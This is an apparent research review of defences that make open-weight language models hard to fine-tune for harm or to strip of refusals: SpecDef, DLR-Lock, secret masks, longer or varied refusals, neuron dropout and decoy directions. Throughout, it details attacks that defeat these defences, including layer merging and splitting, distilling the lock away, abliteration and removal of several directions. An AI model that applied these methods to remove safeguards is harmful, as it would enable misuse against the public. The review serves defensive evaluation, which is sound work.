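Rosati and colleagues ran three main tests on language models. The first was a relearning attack, which is fine-tuning meant to bring back removed knowledge. They trained an unlearned version of Llama-3.1-8B on questions from WMDP-Bio until it scored above 60% on other questions from the same set. In the second test, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails until more than 60% of its answers were harmful. The third was a similar attack on gpt-oss-20b using low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They tried several learning rates in each test, with three runs at each rate.

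| Test | Steps to success without SpecDef | Multiplier 1,000 | Multiplier 10,000 | Multiplier 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relearning, Llama-3.1-8B | 26 to 120 | All runs collapse at four learning rates, some at the fifth | All runs collapse | All runs collapse |
| Harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B | 40 to 293 | Some runs collapse at every learning rate | Some runs collapse at four learning rates, all at the fifth | All runs collapse |
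| Harmful fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b | 193 to 580 | Some runs collapse at two learning rates, all at the third | All runs collapse | Not tested |

A run "collapses" when the model's perplexity doubles. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a model whose perplexity has doubled is much worse at writing. Rosati and colleagues stop the run then and count it as a success for the defence, reasoning that an attacker wants a useful model. They also fine-tuned a protected version of the image generator Stable Diffusion to imitate Van Gogh. With a multiplier of 10,000 on 25 or more matrices, every picture came out black.

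Counting a collapse as a successful defense is reasonable for a single attempt, but an attacker can make many. They can restart from the original download after a failed run, and most of the collapses happened within about 20 steps, so each failure uses very little compute. The results show that ordinary fine-tuning fails at the learning rates that work on the unprotected model if the multiplier is high enough, but they don't measure how much more effort an attacker would need to succeed.

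With a lower multiplier, SpecDef can help the attacker. At the smallest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning of the unprotected Llama took 293 steps. With a multiplier of 1,000, the three runs ended after 33 steps on average, and at least one ended because the model had become harmful rather than because it had collapsed. Inflated weights produce larger gradients, which speed up learning as long as the steps are stable. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this and intend the method only for high multipliers. But a developer must choose the multiplier before release, and the multiplier of 10,000 that stopped relearning on Llama did not reliably stop harmful fine-tuning.

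### Optimisers that take curvature into account

Most of these tests used AdamW, a common optimiser that adjusts the step for each weight separately, which already offers some protection against badly scaled weights. In a small experiment with 64-by-64 matrices, *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* scaled one matrix up and the other down by a factor of 100. Plain gradient descent diverged at two of three learning rates and stalled at the third. Adam, on which AdamW is based, learned at all three, but more slowly.

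An attacker who suspects high curvature could choose an optimiser designed for it. Rosati and colleagues repeated the relearning test with three such optimisers. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate the curvature for each weight and take smaller steps where it is high. Muon takes steps of equal size in all directions, however strongly the gradient points in each. Every run collapsed at a multiplier of 1,000 with Sophia and 10,000 with AdaHessian. With Muon, no run collapsed at 1,000, and at one learning rate the model passed 60% after 140 steps on average, compared with 316 for the unprotected model. It took a multiplier of 100,000 to make every Muon run collapse.

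A smaller experiment suggests why these methods fail at high multipliers. The researchers trained a three-layer network to tell apart points on two intertwined spirals, a task small enough to compute the whole Hessian. SpecDef had put most of the extra curvature into terms that involve weights from different layers, which optimisers like Sophia and AdaHessian leave out. Even Newton's method, which uses the full Hessian, slows down when the curvature changes quickly, and SpecDef often causes this too. Adam's accuracy on the spirals fell from 81% to 65% (guessing would give 50%), and no other optimiser exceeded 65% after SpecDef was applied.

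All of these attackers train the network exactly as the developer published it. The outcome changes if they edit it first.

### Merging the layers back

SpecDef puts no other function between the inflated matrix and its compensating layer, so an attacker can multiply the two together. In the example above, the product is the original matrix, with stretches of 2 and 1. An attacker who does this for every pair recovers the original model, apart from small rounding errors, and can fine-tune it as easily as before. The merged model is also smaller than the published one. Rosati and colleagues concede in a single sentence that an attacker can combine the layers.

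This weakness is hard to remove. With a ReLU, the developer could put the compensation on the opposite side of the activation function from the inflated matrix, because doubling a positive input doubles the output. Most current language models use smoother functions that lack this property, so the developer generally has to put the compensation right next to the inflated matrix to keep the outputs unchanged, which lets an attacker merge the layers.

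Rosati and colleagues did not try to disguise the pairs. They think disguising them may be possible, but they also found an attack that works without knowing where the compensation is.

### Splitting each layer into several

The paper's Theorem 8 describes the attack. Suppose the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the network is M. An attacker can reduce it to the k-th root of M by replacing each layer with k consecutive layers, without changing the network's outputs. If the network has n layers, this adds at most (k − 1) × n layers.

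The case k = 2 shows why. The attacker writes a matrix that stretches vectors by M as a product of two matrices. If the first stretches them by r, the second has to stretch them by M/r. Lowering either factor raises the other, so the larger one is smallest when both equal √M. By the same reasoning, the largest stretch among k matrices is smallest when each stretches by the k-th root of M. If M is a million, that is 1,000 per matrix with two layers, 100 with three, and about 32 with four.

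This trade-off favours the attacker. Suppose the model can be trained once no singular value is above about 32. The attacker then needs four layers in place of each original one if the developer uses a multiplier of a million, and six if the developer uses a billion. The developer can make this thousandfold increase with no extra work, but the attacker needs only two more layers for each original one to undo it. The extra size is temporary because the attacker can multiply the layers back together after fine-tuning.

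The theorem concerns singular values, so the researchers had to test whether lower ones restore normal training. They changed one layer of the unlearned Llama-3.1-8B, split it, and repeated the relearning attack. Without SpecDef, the model took 80 steps to reach about 60%.

| Multiplier | Layers the attacker had to add | Approximate multiplier left in each layer | Steps to reach about 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
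| 100,000 | 1 | 316 | 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 | 178 | 30 |

The model collapsed each time it had one layer fewer than the table shows. Adding three layers to a model of this size adds little to the cost of training it, but the developer had changed only one layer.

For a harder case, they applied SpecDef to every layer of SmolLM2-360M, a small language model that refuses harmful requests. Without SpecDef, ten steps of fine-tuning made more than 70% of its answers harmful. The compensating layers alone increased the model from 360 million to 876 million parameters. To make this larger version trainable again, the attacker needed about four times as many parameters for a multiplier of 100,000, six times for a million and ten times for ten million. The attacker had to do more splitting than for Llama because the inflation left in one layer multiplies with what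 is left in the next. The researchers also found that adding so many layers could make gradients explode.

In the largest attack they describe, the model grew to 4.99 billion parameters, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. They give these figures for the tenfold case, but the parameters and memory both grew by a factor of about 5.7, which fits the sixfold case better. Either way, each step took less than three times as long, and the attack fits on a single graphics card.

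Rosati and colleagues argue that attacks needing fewer computing resources than splitting are unlikely. They tried storing the weights with fewer digits and scaling the large ones down, but both made the model numerically unstable. For SpecDef itself, however, merging the pairs takes fewer resources than splitting. The resources needed for splitting matter only for a defence that hides its compensation well enough to prevent merging. Even then, they are an upper limit on what an attacker would need, since someone may find a better method.

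### Could training hide the instability better?

Instead of using a formula, a developer could train the model to become unstable, which would leave no simple pattern to reverse. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* reports an attempt on a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. The training rewarded high curvature and penalised any change in the outputs. The researchers tried three learning rates and 29 settings for the balance between the reward and the penalty. No run kept the outputs the same while reaching the high curvature that simple rescaling produces. Rewarding curvature in only the first layer, or in a random tenth or half of the weights, did not help.

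They consider the approach self-defeating, because the developer must use gradient-based training to find weights that resist gradient-based training. The experiment is too small to rule out success in a large model. Even if a developer succeeded, an attacker could still split the layers if the instability came from large singular values. Splitting them requires only the published weights.

### Which defences the theorem covers

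Theorem 8 would matter less if developers could raise curvature without changing the weight matrices. Theorem 7 rules this out under three assumptions:

- The network alternates weight matrices with simple functions such as ReLU, which act on each number separately.
- These functions, and their first and second derivatives where they exist, do not amplify their inputs much.
- The inputs have a maximum length.

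The proof covers each part of the network in turn. The inputs and the simple functions can each add only limited curvature. A developer can raise the curvature without limit only by changing the weight matrices, which an attacker can then split.

Transformers do not fit the first assumption exactly, because attention and normalisation act on many numbers at once. Rosati and colleagues argue in a remark that, apart from their weight matrices, these parts also amplify their inputs only to a limited degree, so the result should still hold for transformers. They accept that a very unusual architecture could be an exception.

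Together, the theorems cover defences that keep a model's outputs the same and slow training by inflating the largest singular values of its weights. Rosati and colleagues sometimes make the broader claim that an adaptive attacker can efficiently bypass any mechanism that slows fine-tuning by changing convergence rates. That claim also depends on their reasons for dismissing bad solutions and distant weights, which they take from earlier research and do not prove.

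The paper's appendix describes defences that the theorems do not cover. Several earlier methods, which retrain a model to resist harmful fine-tuning or relearning, leave the singular values almost unchanged. They seem to slow training by making the loss unusually flat for the attacker's examples. The appendix says that "our framework does not rule out these resistance methods as a class". They still proved weak, because a slight, tenfold increase in the singular values made most of the protected models much easier to retrain. The theorems also do not cover a model that never learned the dangerous material, since its protection comes from missing knowledge.

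The theorems also do not apply to the gate in *Gradient Immunity* or to secure hardware, since neither raises curvature. They cover the number of training steps but not the memory or time each step takes. A developer could therefore try to make every step use far more memory and time, even if the attacker needs no more steps than before.

In the safety regime, where there is no attacker, SpecDef prevents accidental retraining but blocks harmless training equally. To fine-tune the model, the hospital would have to merge the layers, which would remove the protection. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later versions could tie the inflated directions to particular kinds of data, so that only harmful training becomes unstable, but they have not built such a version.

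## Can a model be rebuilt so that training it costs far more than running it?

Running a network takes little memory, because the software can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it. Training takes much more. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the gradient for W is gxᵀ, where g is the gradient at the layer's output. The software must therefore keep x until it has computed g, or compute x again.

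DLR-Lock exploits this difference by replacing part of each transformer layer with a long chain of thin layers that computes nearly the same function. Four Apple researchers introduced it in May 2026 in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. Running the model takes one pass through the chain without keeping any intermediate vectors, while training it requires storing or recomputing the vector at every link. An attacker's software could ignore the gate in *Gradient Immunity*, but the chain contains no such instruction to ignore. Nonlinear functions separate the links, so an attacker cannot simply multiply them together, as they could with SpecDef's paired layers.

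### A chain of 141 links

Each transformer layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and then a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately. DLR-Lock replaces only the MLP. If z is the vector that enters this block, the chain starts with h₀ = z, and each link computes

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + αᵢUᵢσ(VᵢN(hᵢ)).

N rescales the vector to a standard size. The matrix Vᵢ reduces it from d components to a much smaller number, r. σ is a smooth function similar to the ReLU, and Uᵢ expands the result back to d components. The trained number αᵢ sets how much the link adds. The last link's output replaces the original block's output.

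In Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, d is 1,024 and each MLP has about 9.4 million weights. With r = 32, each link has 2 × 1,024 × 32 = 65,536 weights, plus 1,024 for the rescaling, so 141 links fit within the weight count of one MLP. Across the model's 28 transformer layers, that makes nearly 4,000 links.

Ordinary training requires storing about 3d numbers per token for each link. The 141 links in one transformer layer therefore require about 440,000 numbers per token, compared with roughly 10,000 for the original MLP. In general, the memory grows in proportion to d/r, which is 32 here. The paper proves that the cost of fine-tuning also grows at least in proportion to d/r. The proof assumes that the attacker stores every intermediate result and needs as many training tokens as before, and that training speed depends on how many tokens fit into memory at once.

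### Why not train the model to resist training?

The Apple team chose a fixed structure after considering ways to train resistance into the weights. They tried to train high curvature into a small network but failed, as the last section described. They also failed to move its weights as far as possible from their starting values, even though simple rescaling can do that without changing the outputs.

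Another idea is to train a barrier between layers that makes gradients explode or vanish. An attacker could delete the barrier unless it replaced a part that the model needs. But a network trained to imitate such a part usually learns a smooth function with well-behaved gradients. Blocking gradients more effectively also makes it harder for the developer to preserve the model's quality. Rosati and colleagues reject the related idea of making gradients too noisy to use, because earlier researchers had easily defeated it.

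Many developers instead train a model against a simulated attacker. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen defences and found that each relies on a limited version of the attack, such as a few simulated training steps. They continued harmful fine-tuning against six of the defences, and in all 72 runs the model ended up more harmful than at release. The developer must choose a defence before release, while the attacker can decide afterwards how long to train. DLR-Lock does not depend on guessing the length of the attack, because the chain adds the same work to every training step.

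### Building the chain without damaging the model

The developer trains the chains in two phases. In the first, each chain learns separately to imitate the block it will replace. The developer runs the original model on web text, records the vectors that enter and leave each block, and minimises the squared error relative to the size of the correct output. In the main experiment, this took 500,000 steps per chain. The remaining errors are small, but they add up across 28 layers, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.5 to 182.

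In the second phase, the developer trains all the chains together and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The new model learns to match the probabilities that the original assigns to its 1,000 most likely next tokens. After 100,000 steps, perplexity had fallen to 23.4, and after 300,000 it was back at 21.5. Training through the chains requires the extra computation that the lock imposes, but the developer has to do it only once.

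The loss is larger on other tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and guessing gives a score of 25%. The other tests in the table cover science, everyday situations and reading comprehension.

| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.3% → 36.8% | 33.7% → 29.0% | 47.3% → 43.5% | 63.8% → 63.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4% → 48.5% | 43.0% → 38.9% | 60.4% → 56.2% | 77.6% → 78.1% |
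| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% → 58.1% | 56.7% → 49.7% | 74.9% → 70.1% | 86.6% → 83.5% |

The drop in MMLU score roughly doubles with each step up in model size, and the locked 8B model keeps little of its lead over the unlocked 1.7B model. The Apple team gives two likely reasons. They used the same amount of text in the second phase for every model, so the larger ones got less training for their size. They also had to use different text from Alibaba's because Alibaba's is not public.

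To remove the mismatch in the text, the team trained three models from scratch and locked them with the text they were trained on. No accuracy score fell by more than 2.9 points. However, these models scored about 25% on MMLU before locking, so MMLU could not show a loss of knowledge. A developer with a larger budget might well lock an 8B model with less loss of quality, but the experiments do not show this.

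None of the benchmarks measures refusals either, and the chains were trained on web text rather than conversations, so it is unclear whether a locked chat model would refuse harmful requests as reliably as the original.

### How much slower the locked model runs

The chain needs about as much arithmetic as the original block, but a processor has to work through its links one after another. Even with special software that Apple's researchers wrote to keep the running vector on the chip between links, a single chain takes roughly two to five times as long as the block it replaces. The whole model slows down less on long texts, because attention, which the lock does not change, makes up more of the work. On Qwen3-8B, reading a single prompt takes 3.46 times as long as before at 1,024 tokens, 1.97 times as long at 4,096, and 1.21 times as long at 32,768.

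These figures cover only how the model reads a prompt. It writes an answer one token at a time, and the chain is slowest relative to the original block when it processes few tokens at once. A person chatting with a local copy may therefore notice the slowdown from the lock more than a company that processes long documents in bulk.

The developer can use fewer, thicker links. With 17 links instead of 143, the modified Qwen3-8B processes a 32,768-token prompt only 2% more slowly than the original. But a shorter chain also saves the attacker memory and time.

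### What fine-tuning costs

To measure the resistance, the Apple team fine-tuned the original and the locked Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia articles at four learning rates. Each run had 5,000 steps and used about 41 million tokens. The locked model learned more slowly and stopped improving at a higher loss, and its training diverged at the highest learning rate. Its best loss was 2.50. The original reached that loss with 4.8 times fewer tokens and eventually got down to 2.34.

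The locked model also needs more arithmetic per token. Ordinary training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to run the network forwards and four to compute the gradients. At the experiment's batch size, the locked model fit into the processor's 80 gigabytes of memory only if the software recomputed the intermediate results. Recomputing them adds two operations, which raises the arithmetic by a factor of 8/6, or 4/3. Together, the two factors give 4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4.

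The paper calls 6.4 a floor because faster software cannot reduce the number of operations. The 4.8 figure, however, was measured using one set of training recipes. Removing the gradual decrease in the learning rate did not help the attacker, but other optimisers or batch sizes might.

The gap in elapsed time was 109-fold. The team warns that this overstates the slowdown an attacker would face, because they used unoptimised software that handles thousands of tiny calculations badly. It slows both the forward pass and the gradients, and an attacker can speed up both with a standard compiler. One training step took 24.1 times as long on the locked model as on the original before compiling, and 5.26 times as long with both models compiled. Multiplying 5.26 by the 4.8-fold difference in tokens gives about 25, a more realistic estimate for an attacker who does not write special training software.

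The team argues that even specially written software could not make training as fast as running the model, because calculating the gradient requires moving a large vector in and out of memory at every link. Such software could still reduce the 25-fold figure, and whoever wrote it could share it.

### Does the resistance come from the length of the chain?

One experiment complicates the explanation. The team made eight locked versions of their own 1.7B model, seven with chains of 142, 71, 35, 17, 8, 4 and 2 links and one with a single wide layer, and fine-tuned each on Wikipedia articles. Versions with longer chains took more time per step, but all eight learned about equally slowly per token and levelled off at about the same loss.

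Length therefore explains the extra time and memory, but not the extra tokens. The team attributes those to the mismatch between the new blocks and the network around them, since even the single layer differs in form from the original MLP. Another possible cause is that any block becomes harder to fine-tune after being trained to imitate another. The team could separate these explanations by training fresh MLPs of the original form to imitate the old ones, then fine-tuning that model, but they report no such test. Without that test, it is hard to predict whether the 4.8-fold difference would persist with a longer and better second phase.

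### Attacks on the lock

The Apple team assumes an adaptive attacker, whose simplest option is to recompute intermediate results instead of storing them. In the experiment, this required about a third more arithmetic but reduced peak memory to 31.8 gigabytes, below the 37.6 that the unlocked model used without recomputing. So although training overhead provably grows with d/r, that growth gives little protection against an attacker who uses this standard technique.

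An attacker can also freeze the chains and train only the rest of the network. Gradients for earlier layers must still pass through each frozen chain, and computing them requires the original input to the rescaling step N. The software must still store about d numbers per link, down from 3d, which comes to about 70 gigabytes for the whole model at the batch size in the experiment. If the software skips the chains, the earlier layers receive incomplete gradients and learn poorly.

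Low-rank adaptation, which trains small added matrices, has the same problem. The team added these matrices to the attention parts of the locked model and tried five learning rates. The best loss was 2.64, worse than the 2.50 from fine-tuning the whole locked model. Training was faster than fine-tuning the whole model, but still much slower than on the unlocked model.

The most serious attack the team tested reverses the developer's procedure. The attacker trains an ordinary MLP to imitate each chain, then trains the whole model to match the locked model's outputs. The attacker runs the locked model but never trains through it, so the lock does not slow the attack. Of the runs on Qwen3-0.6B that came close to the best result, the one that used the fewest operations took 7.5 × 10¹⁸, slightly more than the 6.3 × 10¹⁸ the developer had used for locking.

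Unlocking the model takes about 50 times as much compute as one ordinary 5,000-step fine-tuning run, so it makes little sense for a single task. But at the speed the team measured for compiled training, 50 such runs would take only about 13 hours on one data-centre processor, plus the time needed to run the locked model. The attacker has to do this only once and can then share the unlocked copy.

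The attack could require more computation for two reasons. The recovered model was still improving at the largest budget, so a full recovery would take more. The attacker may also lack the text that the developer used. Other web text slowed the recovery but did not prevent it. After the same amount of computation, perplexity was 15.7 or 16.1, compared with 15.2 for the matching text.

The team did not test an attacker who converts only some of the chains. They argue that this would take less compute than converting all of them and would leave more of the protection in place. But the attacker cares about the total compute for converting and then fine-tuning, which could be lower when converting some of the chains than when converting all or none.

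For example, the attacker could train only the last few transformer layers. Gradients would then never enter the chains in the earlier layers, so the software could discard those layers' results as it does when just running the model. The attacker could also convert the few chains that gradients still pass through. In the *Gradient Immunity* experiments, fine-tuning only the last five layers made unprotected models answer many more harmful requests. Apple's experiments do not include this attack, although their assumptions allow it.

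### What small models can show about large ones

Results vary widely across other sizes and tasks. On Wikipedia articles, the locked Qwen3-1.7B needed ten times as many tokens, more than twice the ratio for the smaller model. The team did not run this test on Qwen3-8B because locking had already made it noticeably worse at predicting Wikipedia text, so the only evidence at that size comes from models the team trained itself. The table shows how many times more tokens the locked versions of those models needed to reach the same result. The last column compares elapsed time, measured using unoptimised software.

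| Fine-tuning data | 0.6B | 1.7B | 8B | Elapsed time, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 40 |
| Instructions and answers (Alpaca) | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 16.5 |
| Harmful answers (BeaverTails) | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 16.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 28 |
| Program code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 26.6 |
| Judging whether a sentence is positive | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 14.7 |

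For Alpaca and BeaverTails, the times run until each model reaches its own best result, and the locked model's is slightly worse.

For harmful answers, which matter most for misuse, the difference in tokens shrinks as the models grow, to only 1.9 times at 8B. With the extra arithmetic for recomputing, the floor is about 2.5 times, well below the 6.4 times for Qwen3-0.6B. The test also measured only how well each model predicted harmful answers it had not seen, not whether the model's own answers became more harmful. These models also had no refusal training to undo.

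The last row may be the best guide to that missing case. The Apple team suggests that the lock hardly slows learning there because the model can already tell positive sentences from negative ones, and fine-tuning only has to bring that ability out. Removing a refusal could be similar, since the model already has the knowledge and just doesn't use it. If so, each training step would be slower, but the attacker would need hardly any more steps.

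The 8B model is also weak evidence for larger ones, such as the larger gpt-oss model, which has 15 times as many parameters. The 8B model was trained on 140 billion tokens, the same as the smaller models, and was worse than the 1.7B model at predicting text and on several benchmarks. The extra memory and arithmetic should carry over to larger models because they follow from the structure. The extra tokens and the effort needed to reverse the lock are measurements that may not carry over, and the effort to reverse the lock was measured on only one model, with 600 million parameters.

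Even a reliable 25-fold increase may not protect much, because attackers often need little training to begin with. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, 20 to 120 training steps brought back removed biology knowledge. The increase would make that the equivalent of 500 to 3,000 steps, which would deter a casual user more than a determined one.

### What the lock does not distinguish

DLR-Lock makes all fine-tuning more expensive, whatever the data. The Apple team presents this as an advantage, because an attacker cannot find a harmful dataset that avoids the cost. But a hospital adapting a model to its discharge letters would see its costs rise by the same multiple, and it has less reason than an attacker to look for a way around the lock. It would have to rely on the developer to fine-tune the model or provide the unlocked version.

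Like the layers in *Gradient Immunity*, DLR-Lock preserves the model's function, so an attacker can still write the beginning of the model's answer or remove a refusal direction without any training. Nobody has tested these attacks on DLR-Lock, but Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that models trained to withstand harmful fine-tuning still gave way to attacks that involved no training. A developer could combine the lock with a defence against such attacks, though each would have to stop its own kind of attack.

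### Secret masks

*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to make fine-tuning less effective without changing the architecture. Early in the original training, the developer picks the 70% of weights with the largest gradients and trains only those from then on. The other 30% keep their random starting values. The developer publishes all the weights but keeps the list of trained ones, called the mask, secret.

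The finished model uses every weight, but only some were trained, and those adapted to the fixed values of the rest. Anyone who fine-tunes the model without the mask changes both groups, which disrupts that adaptation. Wang and colleagues argue that the loss curves steeply in the directions of the untrained weights, so changing them undoes part of what fine-tuning gains. An authorised user can avoid this by using the mask to change only the trained weights.

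They tested the method on two small models, the larger with about 1.1 billion parameters, using a collection of language tests called GLUE. After ordinary fine-tuning, the larger model scored 83% without the mask method and 76% with it on a test of judging whether sentences were positive. On a test of whether a passage answers a question, the scores were 79% and 64%. Both versions had started at about 51%, so the method reduced the benefit of fine-tuning but did not remove it.

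The main objection to the experiment also concerns that starting score. Both tests have two possible answers, so guessing scores about 50%. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* points out that scores near that level cannot show that the mask leaves a model's abilities intact. The models had little ability to lose because they had trained on only about 164 million tokens, less than an eight-hundredth of the number used to train Apple's own models. The same paper misreads the experiment when it also objects that the masked weights take no part in the model's computation. They do take part, but training never changes them.

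The method also depends on the attacker not working out the mask. Wang and colleagues consider an attacker who sees the gradients but does not know what share of the weights the developer trained or how the method affects gradient sizes. They argue that the gradients of trained and untrained weights overlap too much for this attacker to tell them apart. But an adaptive attacker can find both the 70% share and the typical gradient sizes in the paper. Their plot of the overlap also leaves out gradients close to zero, which they say belong mostly to the untrained weights. Those gradients could be the attacker's best clue. Someone who recovered most of the mask would have nearly the same advantage as an authorised user, and in the paper's tests authorised users did at least as well as people without the mask.

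## Can the refusal direction be hidden or spread out?

The defences so far try to make retraining harder, but an attacker can still remove the refusal direction without any training. Researchers have tried to prevent this by changing how a model refuses, so that the direction is harder to find or removing it has less effect.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on harmful and harmless requests, averaged the residual-stream vectors for each group, and took the difference between the two averages as the refusal direction. Removing this direction weakened refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests.

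The attack, often called abliteration, can leave a model's other abilities almost intact. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, applied it to Meta's Llama-2-7B. The share of harmful requests the model refused fell from 100% to 21%, while its MMLU score fell by less than one point.

### Why steering and weight edits are equivalent

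Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and h a vector in the residual stream. The part of h that lies along r is r(rᵀh), so removing it leaves h − r(rᵀh), or (I − rrᵀ)h. The residual stream is a sum of contributions, and each comes from a matrix W acting on some vector z. For each contribution,

(I − rrᵀ)(Wz) = ((I − rrᵀ)W)z.

On the left, the attacker removes the direction r from the activations every time the model runs. On the right, the attacker edits W once and then runs the model normally. If r were the first axis, the edit would set the first row of W to zero. Once the attacker edits everything that writes into the residual stream, nothing along r can enter it.

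Blocking only one of the two methods therefore adds no protection. But both methods require the attacker to estimate r from the released model.

### Longer refusals

Most models refuse in short, nearly identical sentences. Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that this repetition concentrates refusal in one direction. They fine-tuned three small models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with longer responses, each containing a neutral overview of the topic, a refusal and an ethical reason for it. They added 5,711 harmless examples to preserve the models' other abilities.

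They then estimated the refusal direction again from each protected model. They tried candidates from different layers and token positions, and kept the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70% of answers coherent.

| Model | Refusals after the attack, ordinary model | Refusals after the attack, longer refusals | Coherent answers after the attack, longer refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
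| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 96.2% |

With a second model as judge, the protected models had refusal rates between 89% and 95%. Some of these refusals may be broken text, because the judges only decided whether an answer was safe.

The attack also did more damage to the protected models. Llama's MMLU score fell from 46.4% to 41.8%, and the perplexity of the smallest Qwen model rose from 26.7 to 49.5. This suggests that longer refusals tie refusal more closely to the model's other abilities, so removing it harms those abilities more.

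However, the attacker in these tests removed only one direction and looked for it only in the prompt. A protected model begins its answer with an overview and then refuses. An attacker who knew this could look for the direction where the refusal begins, which Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test.

### More varied openings

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) offers an explanation of why repetition matters. In refusal training, the gradient for the vector at the last layer is Wp − wᵣ, where wᵣ is the model's vector for the correct first token of the refusal and Wp is the average of its vectors for all tokens, weighted by its predictions. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes activations towards wᵣ. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for all harmful requests in much the same direction.

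Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank of a matrix, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and rises as they spread over more directions. For a table that marks the first token of each of 80 refusals, it is 80 divided by the number of refusals that start with the most common token. This gives 1 if all the refusals start with the same token, and 8 if they are split evenly among eight first tokens.

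The main experiment used OLMo-2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Labunets fine-tuned copies to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different tokens that could open a refusal from 1 to 16. Labunets then compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings raised the stable rank of the refusal signal, and removing one direction eliminated fewer refusals.

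The study used harmless questions as a stand-in for real refusal training. Labunets did not test attacks on several directions, which are the obvious response to this defence. In the original model, the stable rank was between about 1 and 3, in a residual stream with 2,048 components. Even if varied openings raised the stable rank several times, an attacker might need to remove only a handful of directions. Labunets considers varied refusals unlikely to be a complete defence on their own.

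### Spreading refusal over thousands of neurons

A neuron here is one of the numbers that an MLP computes before it writes to the residual stream. The MLP multiplies each neuron by its own fixed vector and adds the result to the stream. Attackers can disable refusal by finding the neurons that matter most for it and switching them off, which is called pruning.

Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, train a model to refuse without the neurons most important for refusal. They use each neuron's activation and gradient to estimate how much switching it off would weaken refusal. They then switch off the 8,000 most important neurons throughout training, along with a random 15% of the others at each step. The model learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones with these neurons off. All the neurons are switched back on after training.

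This worked well against pruning. After an attacker removed about 3,700 neurons, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered 279 of 313 harmful requests, while the protected version answered 9. In another test, the attacker repeatedly searched for the neurons that had become most important. To reduce refusal to a set threshold, the attacker had to remove 183 neurons from the original model and 8,004 from the protected one.

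Xie and colleagues re-estimated the refusal direction for each protected model and removed it. The protected Llama-3.2-3B then answered 17 of the 313 requests, compared with 133 for the original. The defence hardly helped Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 289 requests with protection and 299 without it.

A likely reason is that thousands of neurons can write along the same direction. An attacker has to find neurons one by one to prune them, but can delete all their contributions along the direction at once by removing it. The extra refusal training may also partly explain the Llama result, since ordinary safety training alone reduced the number of answers from 133 to 55.

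### Decoys

Two projects presented at workshops of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, edit the weights instead of retraining the model. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) leaves the refusal mechanism in place and adds a false signal that distorts the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction.

The method rewires neurons that contribute little to the model so that they respond to the refusal direction. Each rewired neuron adds a decoy signal along a vector u, which is at right angles to the refusal direction. If a is the strength of the refusal signal, the decoy is approximately sβa²u when a is large and very small when a is negative, where s and β set its strength. Harmful requests therefore produce a large signal along u.

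Suppose harmful requests shift the residual stream by 2 units along the refusal direction and by 20 units along the decoy direction. The difference between the averages then points almost entirely along the decoy direction. If a later layer writes one unit of refusal signal, removing the estimated direction leaves 0.99 units of that signal.

On Llama-3-8B, decoys reduced the success rate of the standard attack from 85% to 1.8%. The rate stayed below 10% in all six model families in the main comparison. Each optimisation run took about two minutes on one data-centre processor. With decoys, the success rate of an automated tool that searches for effective weight edits fell from 89% to 18%.

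Muhamed and colleagues assume the attacker knows about the decoys and can inspect all the weights. Such an attacker can remove the estimated direction, estimate again from the altered model, and repeat. Within eight rounds, the attack's success rate reached 65%, compared with 58% for the best of the trained defences they tested. The repeated removal harmed the model, which scored 5.82 after eight rounds on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, compared with 7.89 for the original model before any attack.

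An attacker can also remove several directions at once. The success rate was 4% with one direction and 39% with sixteen. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much the removed directions can overlap with the refusal mechanism:

overlap ≤ R / (Dₖ − S).

Here k is the number of directions the attacker removes, and Dₖ is the strength of the k-th strongest decoy signal. S is the size of everything else in the attacker's comparison, and R is the part of S that comes from refusal. The proof assumes that the decoys are exactly at right angles to the refusal mechanism and that Dₖ is larger than S. It covers an attacker who estimates once, not one who estimates again after each removal.

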